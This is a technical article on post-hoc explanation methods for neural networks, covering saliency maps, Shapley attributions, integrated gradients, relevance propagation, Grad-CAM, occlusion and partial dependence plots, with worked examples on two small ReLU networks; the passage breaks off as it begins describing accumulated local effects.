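# Saliency maps, feature importance and dependence plots: how they explain neural networks and how reliable they are

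## What post-hoc explanations are and what would make one reliable

A post-hoc explanation of a neural network is an account of its predictions, computed after training without changing the network. Three kinds are widely used. A saliency map colors each pixel of one image according to how much it contributed to the prediction. A feature importance ranking orders the inputs by how much the network relies on them across a dataset. A dependence plot shows how the network's average output changes with the value of one input.

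All three belong to the field of explainable AI. People use them to catch a network that relies on the wrong input, to find new associations in scientific data, or to learn what would have to change for a different outcome. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, mention a well-known image classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The snow is a spurious feature, meaning an input that predicts the label in the training data but has no real bearing on the task. An explanation can expose such a fault only if it is correct, and correctness is surprisingly hard to define.

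### A network as a function of its features

To explain a neural network, we treat it as a function that takes a list of numbers x = (x1, ..., xd), called its features, and returns a score for each class it can predict. The features may be pixels, word tokens in numerical form, or columns of a table. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that predicts whether patients in critical care will die, where age and pre-existing conditions are features and death is the target.

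A final step, the softmax, usually turns the class scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains the score before the softmax. This choice matters because the probability of "wolf" can rise merely because the score for "husky" fell.

The network itself consists of layers of neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number, the weight, adds up the products, adds a constant, the bias, and passes the total through an activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which *Deep Learning for Economists* (2024) gives as max(0, x): positive totals pass through and negative ones become zero. Without some such bend, any stack of layers would collapse into a single linear function. Wang and colleagues write a network of m layers as

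f(x) = W^m φ(W^(m−1) φ(... φ(W^1 x + b^1) ...) + b^(m−1)) + b^m

where W^l holds the weights of layer l, b^l its biases, and φ is the activation function. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit the labels in the data. A post-hoc explanation then takes them as fixed.

Image networks often use convolutional layers, which slide the same small grid of weights over the image and compute a weighted sum at each position. A 5 × 5 grid needs 25 weights, while a neuron connected to every pixel of a 100 × 100 image needs 10,000. The output is also a grid, so it roughly preserves where in the image a pattern occurred. The formula above still applies because each output is a weighted sum.

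The partial derivative of a score with respect to x1 is the rate at which the score changes when x1 moves slightly and every other feature stays fixed. The gradient is the list of these rates for all the features. It gives the best linear approximation of a function near a point (Scardapane, 2024, *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland*), but the slopes may be quite different further away. Explanations use the gradient with respect to the input, not the weights as in training.

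### Local and global explanations

A local explanation concerns a single prediction, and a global one concerns the network's behavior over a dataset. In the critical care example, a global method gives age one score for the whole dataset, while a local method gives it a separate score for each patient.

Saliency maps are local explanations. They are meant to show which parts of a single input the prediction came from, and they give each pixel a score called an attribution. Feature importance is global and measures how much the network relies on each feature overall. A high score for age doesn't show whether the predicted risk rises or falls with age. A dependence plot, which is also global, shows the direction and shape of that relationship. Local and global explanations can differ without either being wrong. For example, a rare condition may decide the prediction for the few patients who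 have it but still rank near the bottom in importance for the whole hospital.

Papers use these terms inconsistently. Wang and colleagues, for instance, use "feature importance" as another name for the attribution of a single prediction, so it helps to check which of the two meanings a paper uses.

### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that earlier work often conflated. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the model's output depends on (the model's "true reasoning process"), and plausible if it convinces people. For the wolf classifier, a map that highlights the animal would be plausible but unfaithful, while a map that highlights the snow would be faithful even though it looks like a mistake. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case,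 and give the example of a judge who believes such an explanation for an algorithm's prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

If explanations help people make better decisions, that is a good reason to use the system, but it is not evidence that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights words in a text. It highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

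### Why there is no answer key

For a network trained on real data, there is usually no correct explanation available to check a given explanation against. People cannot supply one because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who already understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need it. The outline of the object in a picture cannot serve as the correct explanation either, because the network may base its classification partly on the background. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) makes this point about pictures of birds and concludes that the true explanation is ill-defined for real datasets.

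The question "how much did each feature contribute?" has no single answer, even for someone who can read every weight in the network. Wang and colleagues point out that there are d unknown scores, one per feature, and only one prediction, so infinitely many sets of scores fit. A common extra requirement, completeness, is that the scores add up to the output minus its average over a baseline, the reference data that stand for a feature being absent, but infinitely many sets still satisfy it. Nor can a feature simply be deleted to see what happens, because the network needs a value for every input. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, note that on natural data the substitute value may introduce artifacts.

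Researchers therefore test reliability indirectly. They randomize a network's weights and check that the explanation changes, remove the features the explanation ranked highest, or build a model whose dependence on its inputs they know in advance. Each test rests on its own assumption, and the November 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that conclusions about faithfulness can vary across tasks and models as a result. Researchers also haven't agreed on how to measure reliability. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that counted more than 400 evaluation metrics in 41 families, and several studies that found many popular metrics unstable.

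Jacovi and Goldberg urge caution in interpreting negative results, because an explanation is simpler than the network and so must lose something. It is therefore always possible to find an input on which the explanation is wrong. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful at all.

### Two networks that agree on every data point

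A very small example makes the problem of correctness concrete. Take two networks, each with two features and a single ReLU neuron:

f(x1, x2) = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

g(x1, x2) = max(0, 2·x1 − 1)

The networks f(x1, x2) = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) and g(x1, x2) = max(0, 2x1 − 1) both have a bias of −1, but f has weights 1 and 1, while g has weights 2 and 0 and so ignores x2. In a dataset where the two features are always equal, x1 = x2 = t, with t spread uniformly between 0 and 1, both networks return max(0, 2t − 1) on every data point, so they are equally accurate. Their outputs differ only on inputs that the data never contain. At x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0.1, for example, f returns 0 and g returns 0.8. Their gradients, however, can differ even at points in the data. At x1 = x2 = 0.9, the gradient is (1, 1) for f and (2, 0) for g.

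An explanation of g's output should state how much of it to credit to x2. At t = 0.9 both networks return 0.8, and their average output over the data is 0.25, which leaves 0.55 to divide between the two features. One widely used rule for this is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. It reveals the features one at a time, credits each with the resulting change in the expected output, and averages these credits over the possible orders. The result depends on how the feature that is still unknown is treated when computing the expected output.

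Suppose first that the unknown feature takes only values that occur in the data alongside the known one. Learning that x2 = 0.9 then also reveals that x1 = 0.9, so the expected output of g rises from 0.25 to 0.8 and x2 is credited with the whole 0.55. If x1 is learned first, x1 is credited with it instead, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.275. Now suppose that the unknown feature keeps its full range of values regardless of the known one. Fixing x2 at 0.9 then doesn't change the average output of g, and x2 gets zero. For f, the two features get equal shares under either rule, because f depends on both inputs in the same way.

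| Network | Unknown feature | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | follows the data | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| f | keeps its full range | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| g | follows the data | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| g | keeps its full range | 0.55 | 0 |

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) named the two options in their paper *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. An explanation that is true to the model credits only the features the model uses, so it must treat f and g differently. If it is instead true to the data, it accounts for correlations among the features and must treat f and g the same. Sarpong and Commey observe that the two approaches agree in general only when the features are independent, and real features rarely are.

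Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that only the first approach makes sense. Their central example, which is close to g, is a function that returns x1, on data where x1 and x2 are always equal. Following the data gives x2 a share of the credit, although changing x2 never changes the output. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same thing in a linear model of diabetes progression, where seven of the ten features received credit despite having no influence on the model. They worry that a fairness auditor might conclude that a model uses a forbidden feature when it does not.

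Chen and colleagues think it can be useful to credit a feature the model doesn't use. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from survey data on 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. Attributions that followed the data still gave body mass index some of the credit, because it correlates with features the model did use. This could help an auditor looking for hidden stand-ins for a sensitive feature.

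Their two other experiments suggest that the right choice depends on the purpose. In one, they trained a model of loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by attribution, and set the top features to their average values one by one. A rejected applicant needs the predicted risk to fall, and it fell much faster with the ranking that was true to the model. In the other, they took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The ranking that was true to the data recovered more of the 40. The model had used only a few genes from each correlated group, so the ranking that was true to the model missed genes that affected the response. Both models were linear, and although the loan records and gene measurements were real, the changes to the applicants' features and the drug response were simulated. But g shows that the same choice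 arises for a neural network. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as a source of controversy.

An explanation that is true to the model can depend on inputs that never occur. To find out that g ignores x2, for example, one has to run it on pairs such as (0.4, 0.9). *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for Shapley values, objects that a model's output on implausible combinations has little practical relevance, though it concedes that the approach remains popular because it is much simpler to compute. The objection has some force for f and g, since nothing in the data favors one network over the other, but not if the inputs might change. If x2 came from a sensor that could fail, an engineer would need to know how f and g differ.

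Faithfulness concerns the model, so an explanation that attributes part of g's output to x2 is unfaithful, however well it describes the data. Jacovi and Goldberg find that much of the literature assumes that two models which make the same predictions must reason in the same way, and therefore that a method which explains them differently is unfaithful. If "the same predictions" means predictions on the data, a method that describes f and g correctly would fail a test based on this assumption. The test is fair only for models that agree on every possible input.

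A faithful explanation can still mislead someone who wants to learn about the world rather than the model. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Baseline blood pressure varies with age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading, and a faithful explanation will assign some importance to age. A doctor who takes this to mean that age and the disease are linked would be wrong.

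## How saliency maps are computed

Saliency methods compute an attribution for every pixel, and they differ mainly in which parts of the network they use. Some use the true gradient of the class score. Others run the backward pass with altered rules, combine the activations of an inner layer, or compare only the network's outputs. The two networks from the previous section, f(x1, x2) = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) and g(x1, x2) = max(0, 2x1 − 1), are small enough to try most of these methods on by hand.

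### True gradients

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, reasoned from a linear model, S(x) = w·x + b, in which the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. For a deep network, they took the gradient at a particular image x0 as the weights:

S_c(x) ≈ w·x + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂x at x0

To compute the map, one runs the image through the network, picks a class c, and uses backpropagation to find the derivative of the class's score with respect to each pixel value. Backpropagation, which is also used in training to adjust the weights, applies the chain rule backward through the layers and gives all the derivatives in one pass. A color pixel has three values (red, green and blue), so Simonyan and colleagues took the largest of the three absolute derivatives as the pixel's attribution.

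"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" used saliency maps to locate objects, on the expectation that the pixels where a small change affects the class score most would lie on the object. In a 2013 contest for locating objects in photographs, boxes drawn from these maps failed on 46.4% of the test images, with five guesses allowed per image. The winning entry failed on 29.9%, but it was trained on object locations, while the network used for the maps was trained only on class labels. The maps evidently carry some information about where objects are, though this alone doesn't show that they are faithful.

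At (1, 1) the gradient of f is (1, 1). At (0.4, 0.4) it is (0, 0), because the neuron's total is −0.2 and the ReLU outputs zero. Both features would affect the output if they rose a little.

Gradient maps of photographs tend to look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the picture. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, traced how the derivatives for one pixel changed as they moved an image slightly, by an amount invisible to a person. The derivatives swung sharply although the classification stayed correct. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image n times and average the n gradient maps:

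SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ ∂S_c/∂x at x + ε_k, with each ε_k drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

SmoothGrad averages the gradients from several noisy copies of an image. "SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports that noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that the maps changed little beyond 50 samples. The VarGrad variant takes the variance of these gradients instead of their mean.

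Sarpong and Commey show that the SmoothGrad average is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the network. For f at (0.4, 0.4) with σ = 0.2, about 24% of the noisy copies land where the neuron is active, so SmoothGrad gives roughly (0.24, 0.24) instead of (0, 0). Whether this is better depends on whether the goal is to explain f at that point or around it. The noise can also push pixels outside the valid range from black to white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) treats this as a separate source of noise and puts its share at up to 12.62% in a simple experiment.

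Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye on 200 images. They acknowledged that the scattered pixels in a raw gradient map might correctly describe the network, so a smoother map could be less faithful even though it is more plausible.

The way the derivatives are drawn also affects how clear the map is. Smilkov and colleagues kept the sign of the derivative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black, but found absolute values clearer for photographs, where a ball may be darker or lighter than its background. They also capped the values at the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

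Another simple method multiplies each derivative by the value of the feature, x_i · ∂S_c/∂x_i. In a linear model, this product is exactly what the feature adds to the score. For f at (1, 1), the method gives (1, 1), which sums to 2 although the output is 1, because the products leave out the bias of −1. In a ReLU network without biases, the products do add up to the output. It is enough that the network is linear along the line from zero to the input, although Sarpong and Commey limit this result to linear models. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black has the value 0, a black ball on a white background can never be highlighted. The sharp edges in such a map may also come from the picture rather than the gradient.

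All these methods need access to the network's derivatives but little else. They work on both convolutional networks and transformers, provided the score is differentiable almost everywhere.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

A feature can be decisive and still have a gradient of zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

h(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

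which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the feature has raised the output from 0 to 1, yet the gradient is 0. Researchers call this saturation. An image classifier can saturate in a similar way once a picture contains ample evidence for a class, so that a little more or less of it barely moves the score. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, mention gradient times input as a possible remedy, but here it gives 2 × 0 = 0.

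Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, instead collects the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

For h, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The integral is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the correct credit of 1.

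For f at (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline, the line consists of the points (α, α). The gradient is (0, 0) up to α = 0.5 and (1, 1) afterwards, so each feature gets 0.5. For g, the gradient on the second half is (2, 0), so the features get (1, 0). In both cases the attributions sum to 1, the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline. This property, completeness, holds in general. By the chain rule, the output changes along the line at a rate equal to the sum, over all features, of the derivative times the feature's total change from the baseline. Integrating this rate along the line gives the total change in output.

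In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over m points on the line. With five evenly spaced points for f, at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, three fall on the active half, and each feature gets 0.6. The sum is 1.2 instead of 1, so five points are too few. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend this check, and found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to bring the sum within 5% of the correct total. With a single step, taken at the input itself, and a baseline of zero, the method reduces to gradient times input.

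Any other path from the baseline to the input also satisfies completeness, but could divide the credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal credit to two features with interchangeable roles and equal values. Averaging over several paths can also meet this requirement. For the function min(x1, x2), with (0, 0) as the baseline and (1, 3) as the input, integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to x1. The Shapley value, which averages over paths that switch on one feature at a time, gives each feature 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between these results is somewhat subjective.

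The choice of baseline affects the attributions at least as much as the choice of path. If we explain f at (1, 1) using the baseline (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), the attributions change from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1), because only x2 differs between the baseline and the input. Both sets of attributions are complete, but they explain the change in f from different baselines.

For images, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black picture as the baseline because they want one with a score near zero and no signal of its own. A score near zero is not enough, because someone could alter a photograph of a microscope slightly until its score for "elephant" is zero, and traces of the altered photograph would then show up in the attributions. With a black baseline, however, a black ball gets no credit even if the network relies on it, because a pixel that equals its baseline always gets none. The line from the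 black image to the input also passes through dim pictures unlike anything in the training data, where nothing has constrained the gradient. Sarpong and Commey list several alternatives, including a blurred copy of the image and the average training image, which is a uniform gray for ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Another option, expected gradients, averages the attributions over many baselines drawn from the training data. None of these options is neutral in every case.

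### Altered backward passes

Some methods send a signal from the output back to the pixels, as backpropagation does, but process it differently along the way. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to see which pattern in an image had activated a particular neuron in the middle of a network. Their DeconvNet keeps that neuron's activation, sets all others in its layer to zero, and then undoes the layers one by one. Many convolutional networks contain max pooling, a step that keeps only the largest value in each small neighborhood. DeconvNet records where each largest value came from and puts the signal back there. It then passes the signal through a ReLU and applies the layer's weights, flipped vertically and horizontally, to reach the layer below.

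Simonyan and colleagues showed that DeconvNet's steps match ordinary backpropagation everywhere except at the ReLU. Suppose a ReLU receives the total z on the forward pass and the signal R from the layer above on the backward pass. Backpropagation passes R on if z is positive, whereas DeconvNet ignores z and passes R on if R is positive.

In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues built a network without max pooling and found that DeconvNet did not produce sharp pictures for its higher layers. They combined the two conditions into guided backpropagation, which passes R on only if z and R are both positive.

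| Forward total z | Signal from above R | Backpropagation | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation was designed to block signals from neurons that lower the activation under study. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains that a pixel then stands out only if it connects to the output along a path where every ReLU is active and every derivative is positive. The resulting maps are crisp, but they can miss inputs that raise the output. In h(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), for example, raising x suppresses a neuron that suppresses the output. At x = 0.5 the true gradient is 1, but the signal that reaches the ReLU from above is −1, so guided backpropagation discards it and gives x a score of 0. Springenberg and colleagues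 noted that neither method computes a true gradient, and Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation fails their randomization tests.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, redistributes the score itself. It starts with the output as the total "relevance" and hands it down layer by layer, in proportion to what each neuron contributed. If neuron i has activation a_i and the weight w_ij connects it to neuron j above, its contribution is z_ij = a_i · w_ij, and its relevance is

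R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j

where k runs over all the neurons that feed into j. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' scores add up to the output. For f at (1, 1) both features contribute 1, so each gets half of the output. The division becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. The ε-rule therefore adds a small constant to the denominator, and another variant, the γ-rule, gives extra weight to positive contributions. People often use different rules for different layers.

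DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a baseline input. At a ReLU, it replaces the derivative with the change in the neuron's output divided by the change in its total input. For h, with 0 as the baseline and 2 as the input, the total inside the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 0.5. Multiplying this ratio by the weights and the change in x credits x with the full change of 1 in h. The gradient at 2 is zero, but DeepLIFT still gives x credit because the change from baseline to input extends beyond the flat region.

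Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP and DeepLIFT can explain two networks differently even when they give the same output for every possible input. An example for LRP is the pair

max(0, max(0, x1) − max(0, x2) − 1) and max(0, max(0, x1 − 1) − max(0, x2))

Both networks return 1 at (3, 1), but the rule above gives (1.5, −0.5) for one and (2, −1) for the other. The sources disagree about how general this failure is. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats the objection, while Sarpong and Commey count LRP's standard rules as consistent for some architectures. The treatment of biases may partly explain the disagreement. If each bias takes a share of the relevance, as an input would, both networks get (3, −1), which is gradient times input. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that the ε-rule equals gradient times input in ReLU networks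 without biases.

Methods in this group assume more about the architecture than gradients do. Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet are defined by how they handle ReLUs. LRP and DeepLIFT need a rule for every type of layer, so someone has to invent a rule for each new type.

### Internal activations

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, criticized guided backpropagation for producing almost the same map for every class. For a picture of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" also shows the dog. They instead used the last convolutional layer, where neurons respond to parts of objects but still preserve the parts' rough positions in the image. Each of the layer's feature maps, A^k, is a small grid of activations for one pattern.

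Grad-CAM works in three steps. It computes the gradient of the class score y^c, before the softmax, with respect to every cell of every feature map. It then averages these gradients over the Z cells of each map to get one weight per map:

α_k = (1/Z) · Σ_ij ∂y^c/∂A^k_ij

Finally it adds up the maps with these weights and removes negative values:

L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k · A^k)

Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because regions with negative values probably belong to other classes, and found that the maps located objects less well without it. The result is a coarse grid, 14 × 14 in the networks they used, which is then enlarged to the size of the image. An earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM), took the weights from the network's final layer. This works only if the network averages each feature map and feeds the averages straight into that layer. Other networks had to be rebuilt and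 retrained, which lowered their accuracy by about three percentage points in Selvaraju and colleagues' comparison.

Grad-CAM can locate a cat but can't show the stripes that make it a tiger cat. Guided Grad-CAM adds this detail by multiplying the enlarged Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel, by the map from guided backpropagation. The result shows fine detail in the regions relevant to the class. It also inherits guided backpropagation's altered ReLU rule, and Adebayo and colleagues found that, like guided backpropagation, it fails the randomization tests, while plain Grad-CAM passes.

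The averaging step alone can make Grad-CAM highlight cells that lower the class score. For example, a single feature map might have two cells, both with activation 1, and a gradient of 3 at the first cell and −1 at the second. The average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM highlights both cells equally, although the second cell's activation lowers the score. HiResCAM avoids this by multiplying each activation by its own gradient, which gives 3 and −1. Grad-CAM++ changes the averaging to handle several objects of the same class. Score-CAM uses each feature map as a mask over the image and takes the resulting class score as that map's weight, so it needs no gradients.

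These methods require a layer whose activations are still arranged in a grid that matches the layout of the image. They also assume that each cell in the grid represents the matching patch of the image, which is only roughly true because each cell draws on a wider area.

### Outputs alone

Zeiler and Fergus also asked more directly whether a classifier was using the object or its surroundings. They slid a gray square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The attribution of a patch is the drop in output when the square covers it:

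occlusion score of patch p = F(x) − F(x with p replaced)

In one of their pictures, covering a Pomeranian's face sharply reduced the probability of "pomeranian", and the network's top answer became "tennis ball", which matched the ball still visible in the picture. The part of a picture that activates a feature map most strongly is not always the part that most affects the output. In another picture, lettering on a car produced the strongest activation in the feature map they examined, but the classification depended most on the wheel.

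For f at (1, 1), replacing either feature with 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Because f needs both features, occlusion attributes the full drop to each, so each scores 1 and the scores sum to 2, twice the output. The opposite error occurs when either feature is enough on its own. If a function returns the larger of x1 and x2, replacing either one with 0 at (1, 1) changes nothing, and both score 0. The fill value is also a baseline, and changing it from 0 to 0.5 lowers the scores for f to 0.5 each.

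RISE hides many parts of the image at once. It generates thousands of random masks, each of which leaves a pixel visible with probability p, and runs the network on every masked image. A pixel's score is the average output over the masks that leave it visible:

RISE_i = (1/(N·p)) · Σ_n F(x ⊙ M_n) · M_n,i

where N is the number of masks, M_n,i is 1 if mask n leaves pixel i visible and 0 if not, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Because a mask can hide two copies of the same evidence together, RISE can detect the backup that occlusion misses.

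The table gives the scores of f and g at (1, 1), with 0 as the baseline wherever a method needs one and p = 0.5 for RISE.

| Method | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Gradient times input | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Integrated gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| LRP, no share for the bias | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| Occlusion | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
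| RISE | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) |

RISE is the only method that gives x2 a nonzero score in g, even though g ignores x2. The output of g averages 0.5 over all masks, so any irrelevant pixel scores 0.5. A RISE map is therefore informative only where its scores differ from that average.

Occlusion and RISE work with any architecture, even when one can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. However, they need many runs of the network, and the partly hidden images they use may be unlike anything in its training data.

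### Transformers and language models

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are patches of an image or pieces of text, and represents each as a list of numbers. Its layers use attention to pass information between tokens. The network computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It compares the query of token i with the key of token j to get a number Z_ij, then applies a softmax across j to get attention weights A_ij that sum to 1. Token i then receives the average of the values, weighted by A_ij.

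Gradients, occlusion and RISE work on vision transformers without change, but Grad-CAM needs a workaround. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) arrange the patch tokens back into a grid to serve as feature maps. The standard vision transformer classifies from only one extra token, the class token, so the patch tokens in the final output get no gradient. Nishankar and colleagues therefore use the activations at the start of the last block.

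Attention rollout reads the attention weights directly. It averages them over the parallel "heads" of each layer, mixes in the identity matrix I, because each token also passes its own contents on unchanged, and multiplies the layers together:

R_L = ½(A_L + I) · R_(L−1), starting from R_0 = I

The class token's row in the final matrix gives a score for every patch. If the class token of a one-layer network puts 80% of its attention on one patch and 20% on another, the patches score 0.4 and 0.1, and the class token itself scores 0.5. The calculation doesn't use the class score, so the map is the same for "cat" and "dog". It also leaves out what the values contain and what the layers between the attention steps do with them. Sundararajan and colleagues raised a similar objection about older translation networks, where a word could influence the output by routes other than attention.

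AttnLRP extends relevance propagation to attention. A token's new contents are a product of attention weights and values, so it gives half of the relevance to each. To get from the attention weights back through the softmax, it uses a linear approximation at the current input:

R(Z_ij) = Z_ij · Σ_k (∂A_ik/∂Z_ij) · R(A_ik)/A_ik

The relevance of Z_ij is then split equally between the query and the key that produced it, and from there goes to the layer below. These rules work only for standard attention. Nishankar and colleagues could apply AttnLRP to only one of the seven vision transformers they studied, because the AttnLRP software had no rules for the attention mechanisms in the other six. They could not apply rollout to those six either, because those models have no class token.

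In a language model the features are word tokens, which can't be changed by a small amount, so gradient methods work on each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network. They compute an attribution for each number and add these up to score the token, which preserves completeness. Occlusion deletes or replaces the token. For integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues use an embedding of all zeros as the baseline. It doesn't correspond to an actual word, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

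A model that writes text makes a new prediction for each token it produces, so each output token has its own map over the tokens before it. Sundararajan and colleagues computed such maps for a system that translated "good morning ladies and gentlemen" into German. They attributed the probability of each German token to the English tokens, using 100 to 1,000 steps because the network was highly nonlinear. The method attributed "Morgen" mostly to "morning" and "und" mostly to "and". The results were less reassuring for another network, which sorted questions by the type of answer they call for, because the attributions showed that it used the name "charles" as a cue for a yes-or-no question.

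## How dependence plots are computed and where they mislead

A dependence plot has the values of one feature on the horizontal axis and the network's average output on the vertical axis. *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) mentions published plots of how age and cholesterol affect the predicted probability of heart disease, and of how aridity affects flood trends.

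Dependence plots suit tables because a column means the same thing in every row. They suit images less well because the central pixel may show fur in one photograph and sky in the next, so we learn little about the network from the average effect of brightening that pixel. An image of 100 × 100 pixels would also need 10,000 curves, whereas *pdp*, an article on software for drawing these plots, describes them as typically covering one to three features that an analyst has already identified as important.

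### Partial dependence and individual curves

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced the most popular version, the partial dependence plot. Let F be the network and let x_i,rest be the values of all features except x1 in row i of a table with n rows. The partial dependence on x1 is

PD(x1) = E[F(x1, X_rest)] ≈ (1/n) · Σ_i F(x1, x_i,rest)

where E stands for the average over the data. To estimate it, one picks a value for x1, writes that value into every row, runs the network on all the rows and averages the outputs. Repeating this for a grid of values gives the curve.

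Suppose the network f(x1, x2) = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) from the earlier sections is applied to five rows of data, in which x1 and x2 both equal 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. Setting x1 to 0.6 in every row gives outputs of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Their average, 0.18, is the value of the dependence curve for x1 at 0.6. If the data are instead spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the curve is x1²/2, which is also 0.18 at 0.6. With the same uniform data, the x1 curve for g(x1, x2) = max(0, 2x1 − 1) is identical to g, and the x2 curve is flat at 0.25, as it should be because x2 does not affect g.

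Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed drawing one curve per row before any averaging. They called these individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves:

ICE_i(x1) = F(x1, x_i,rest)

For f, the curve for the row with x2 = 0.9 starts to rise at x1 = 0.1, while the curve for the row with x2 = 0.1 stays at zero until x1 = 0.9. The partial dependence plot is the average of all the ICE curves.

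### Inputs that never occur

None of the five inputs used to compute the value of 0.18 can occur in the data, where x1 always equals x2. Whenever features are correlated, partial dependence relies on extrapolation, which means running a model on inputs far from its training data. At x1 = 0.4, for example, the curve for f is 0.08 because of pairs such as (0.4, 0.9), although f returns 0 for every data point with x1 below 0.5. Shuffling a column to measure its importance creates the same kind of input.

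We at least know the formula for f, but a trained network has had no examples in these regions, so its outputs there may be almost arbitrary. The problem is common in practice. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) lists highly correlated inputs among the conditions in engineering that often cause problems for explanation methods.

An obvious remedy is to average only over rows where x1 already has roughly the right value:

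C(x1) = E[F(x1, X_rest) | X1 = x1] ≈ the average of F(x1, x_i,rest) over rows with x_i1 close to x1

This is the conditional plot. Many papers call it a marginal plot, but some software uses that name for partial dependence, so readers can't tell from the label alone which curve a figure shows.

The conditional plot stays within the data but mixes the effects of the features. For f it is max(0, 2x1 − 1), which climbs to 1, twice as high as partial dependence, because x2 rises along with x1 and the curve includes the effect of both. The result for g is worse, because the curve for x2 is max(0, 2x2 − 1) even though x2 has no influence on g. It rises only because rows with a high x2 also have a high x1. Both features of both networks get the same curve. The conditional plot is what Chen and colleagues call true to the data, but it is unfaithful as an account of g. The same problem in regression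 is called omitted variable bias, where the estimated effect of one variable includes the influence of correlated variables that the analyst left out.

### Accumulated local effects

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, which he later revised with Zhu, set out to avoid both problems by averaging changes in the output instead of the output itself. He called the result accumulated local effects, or ALE:

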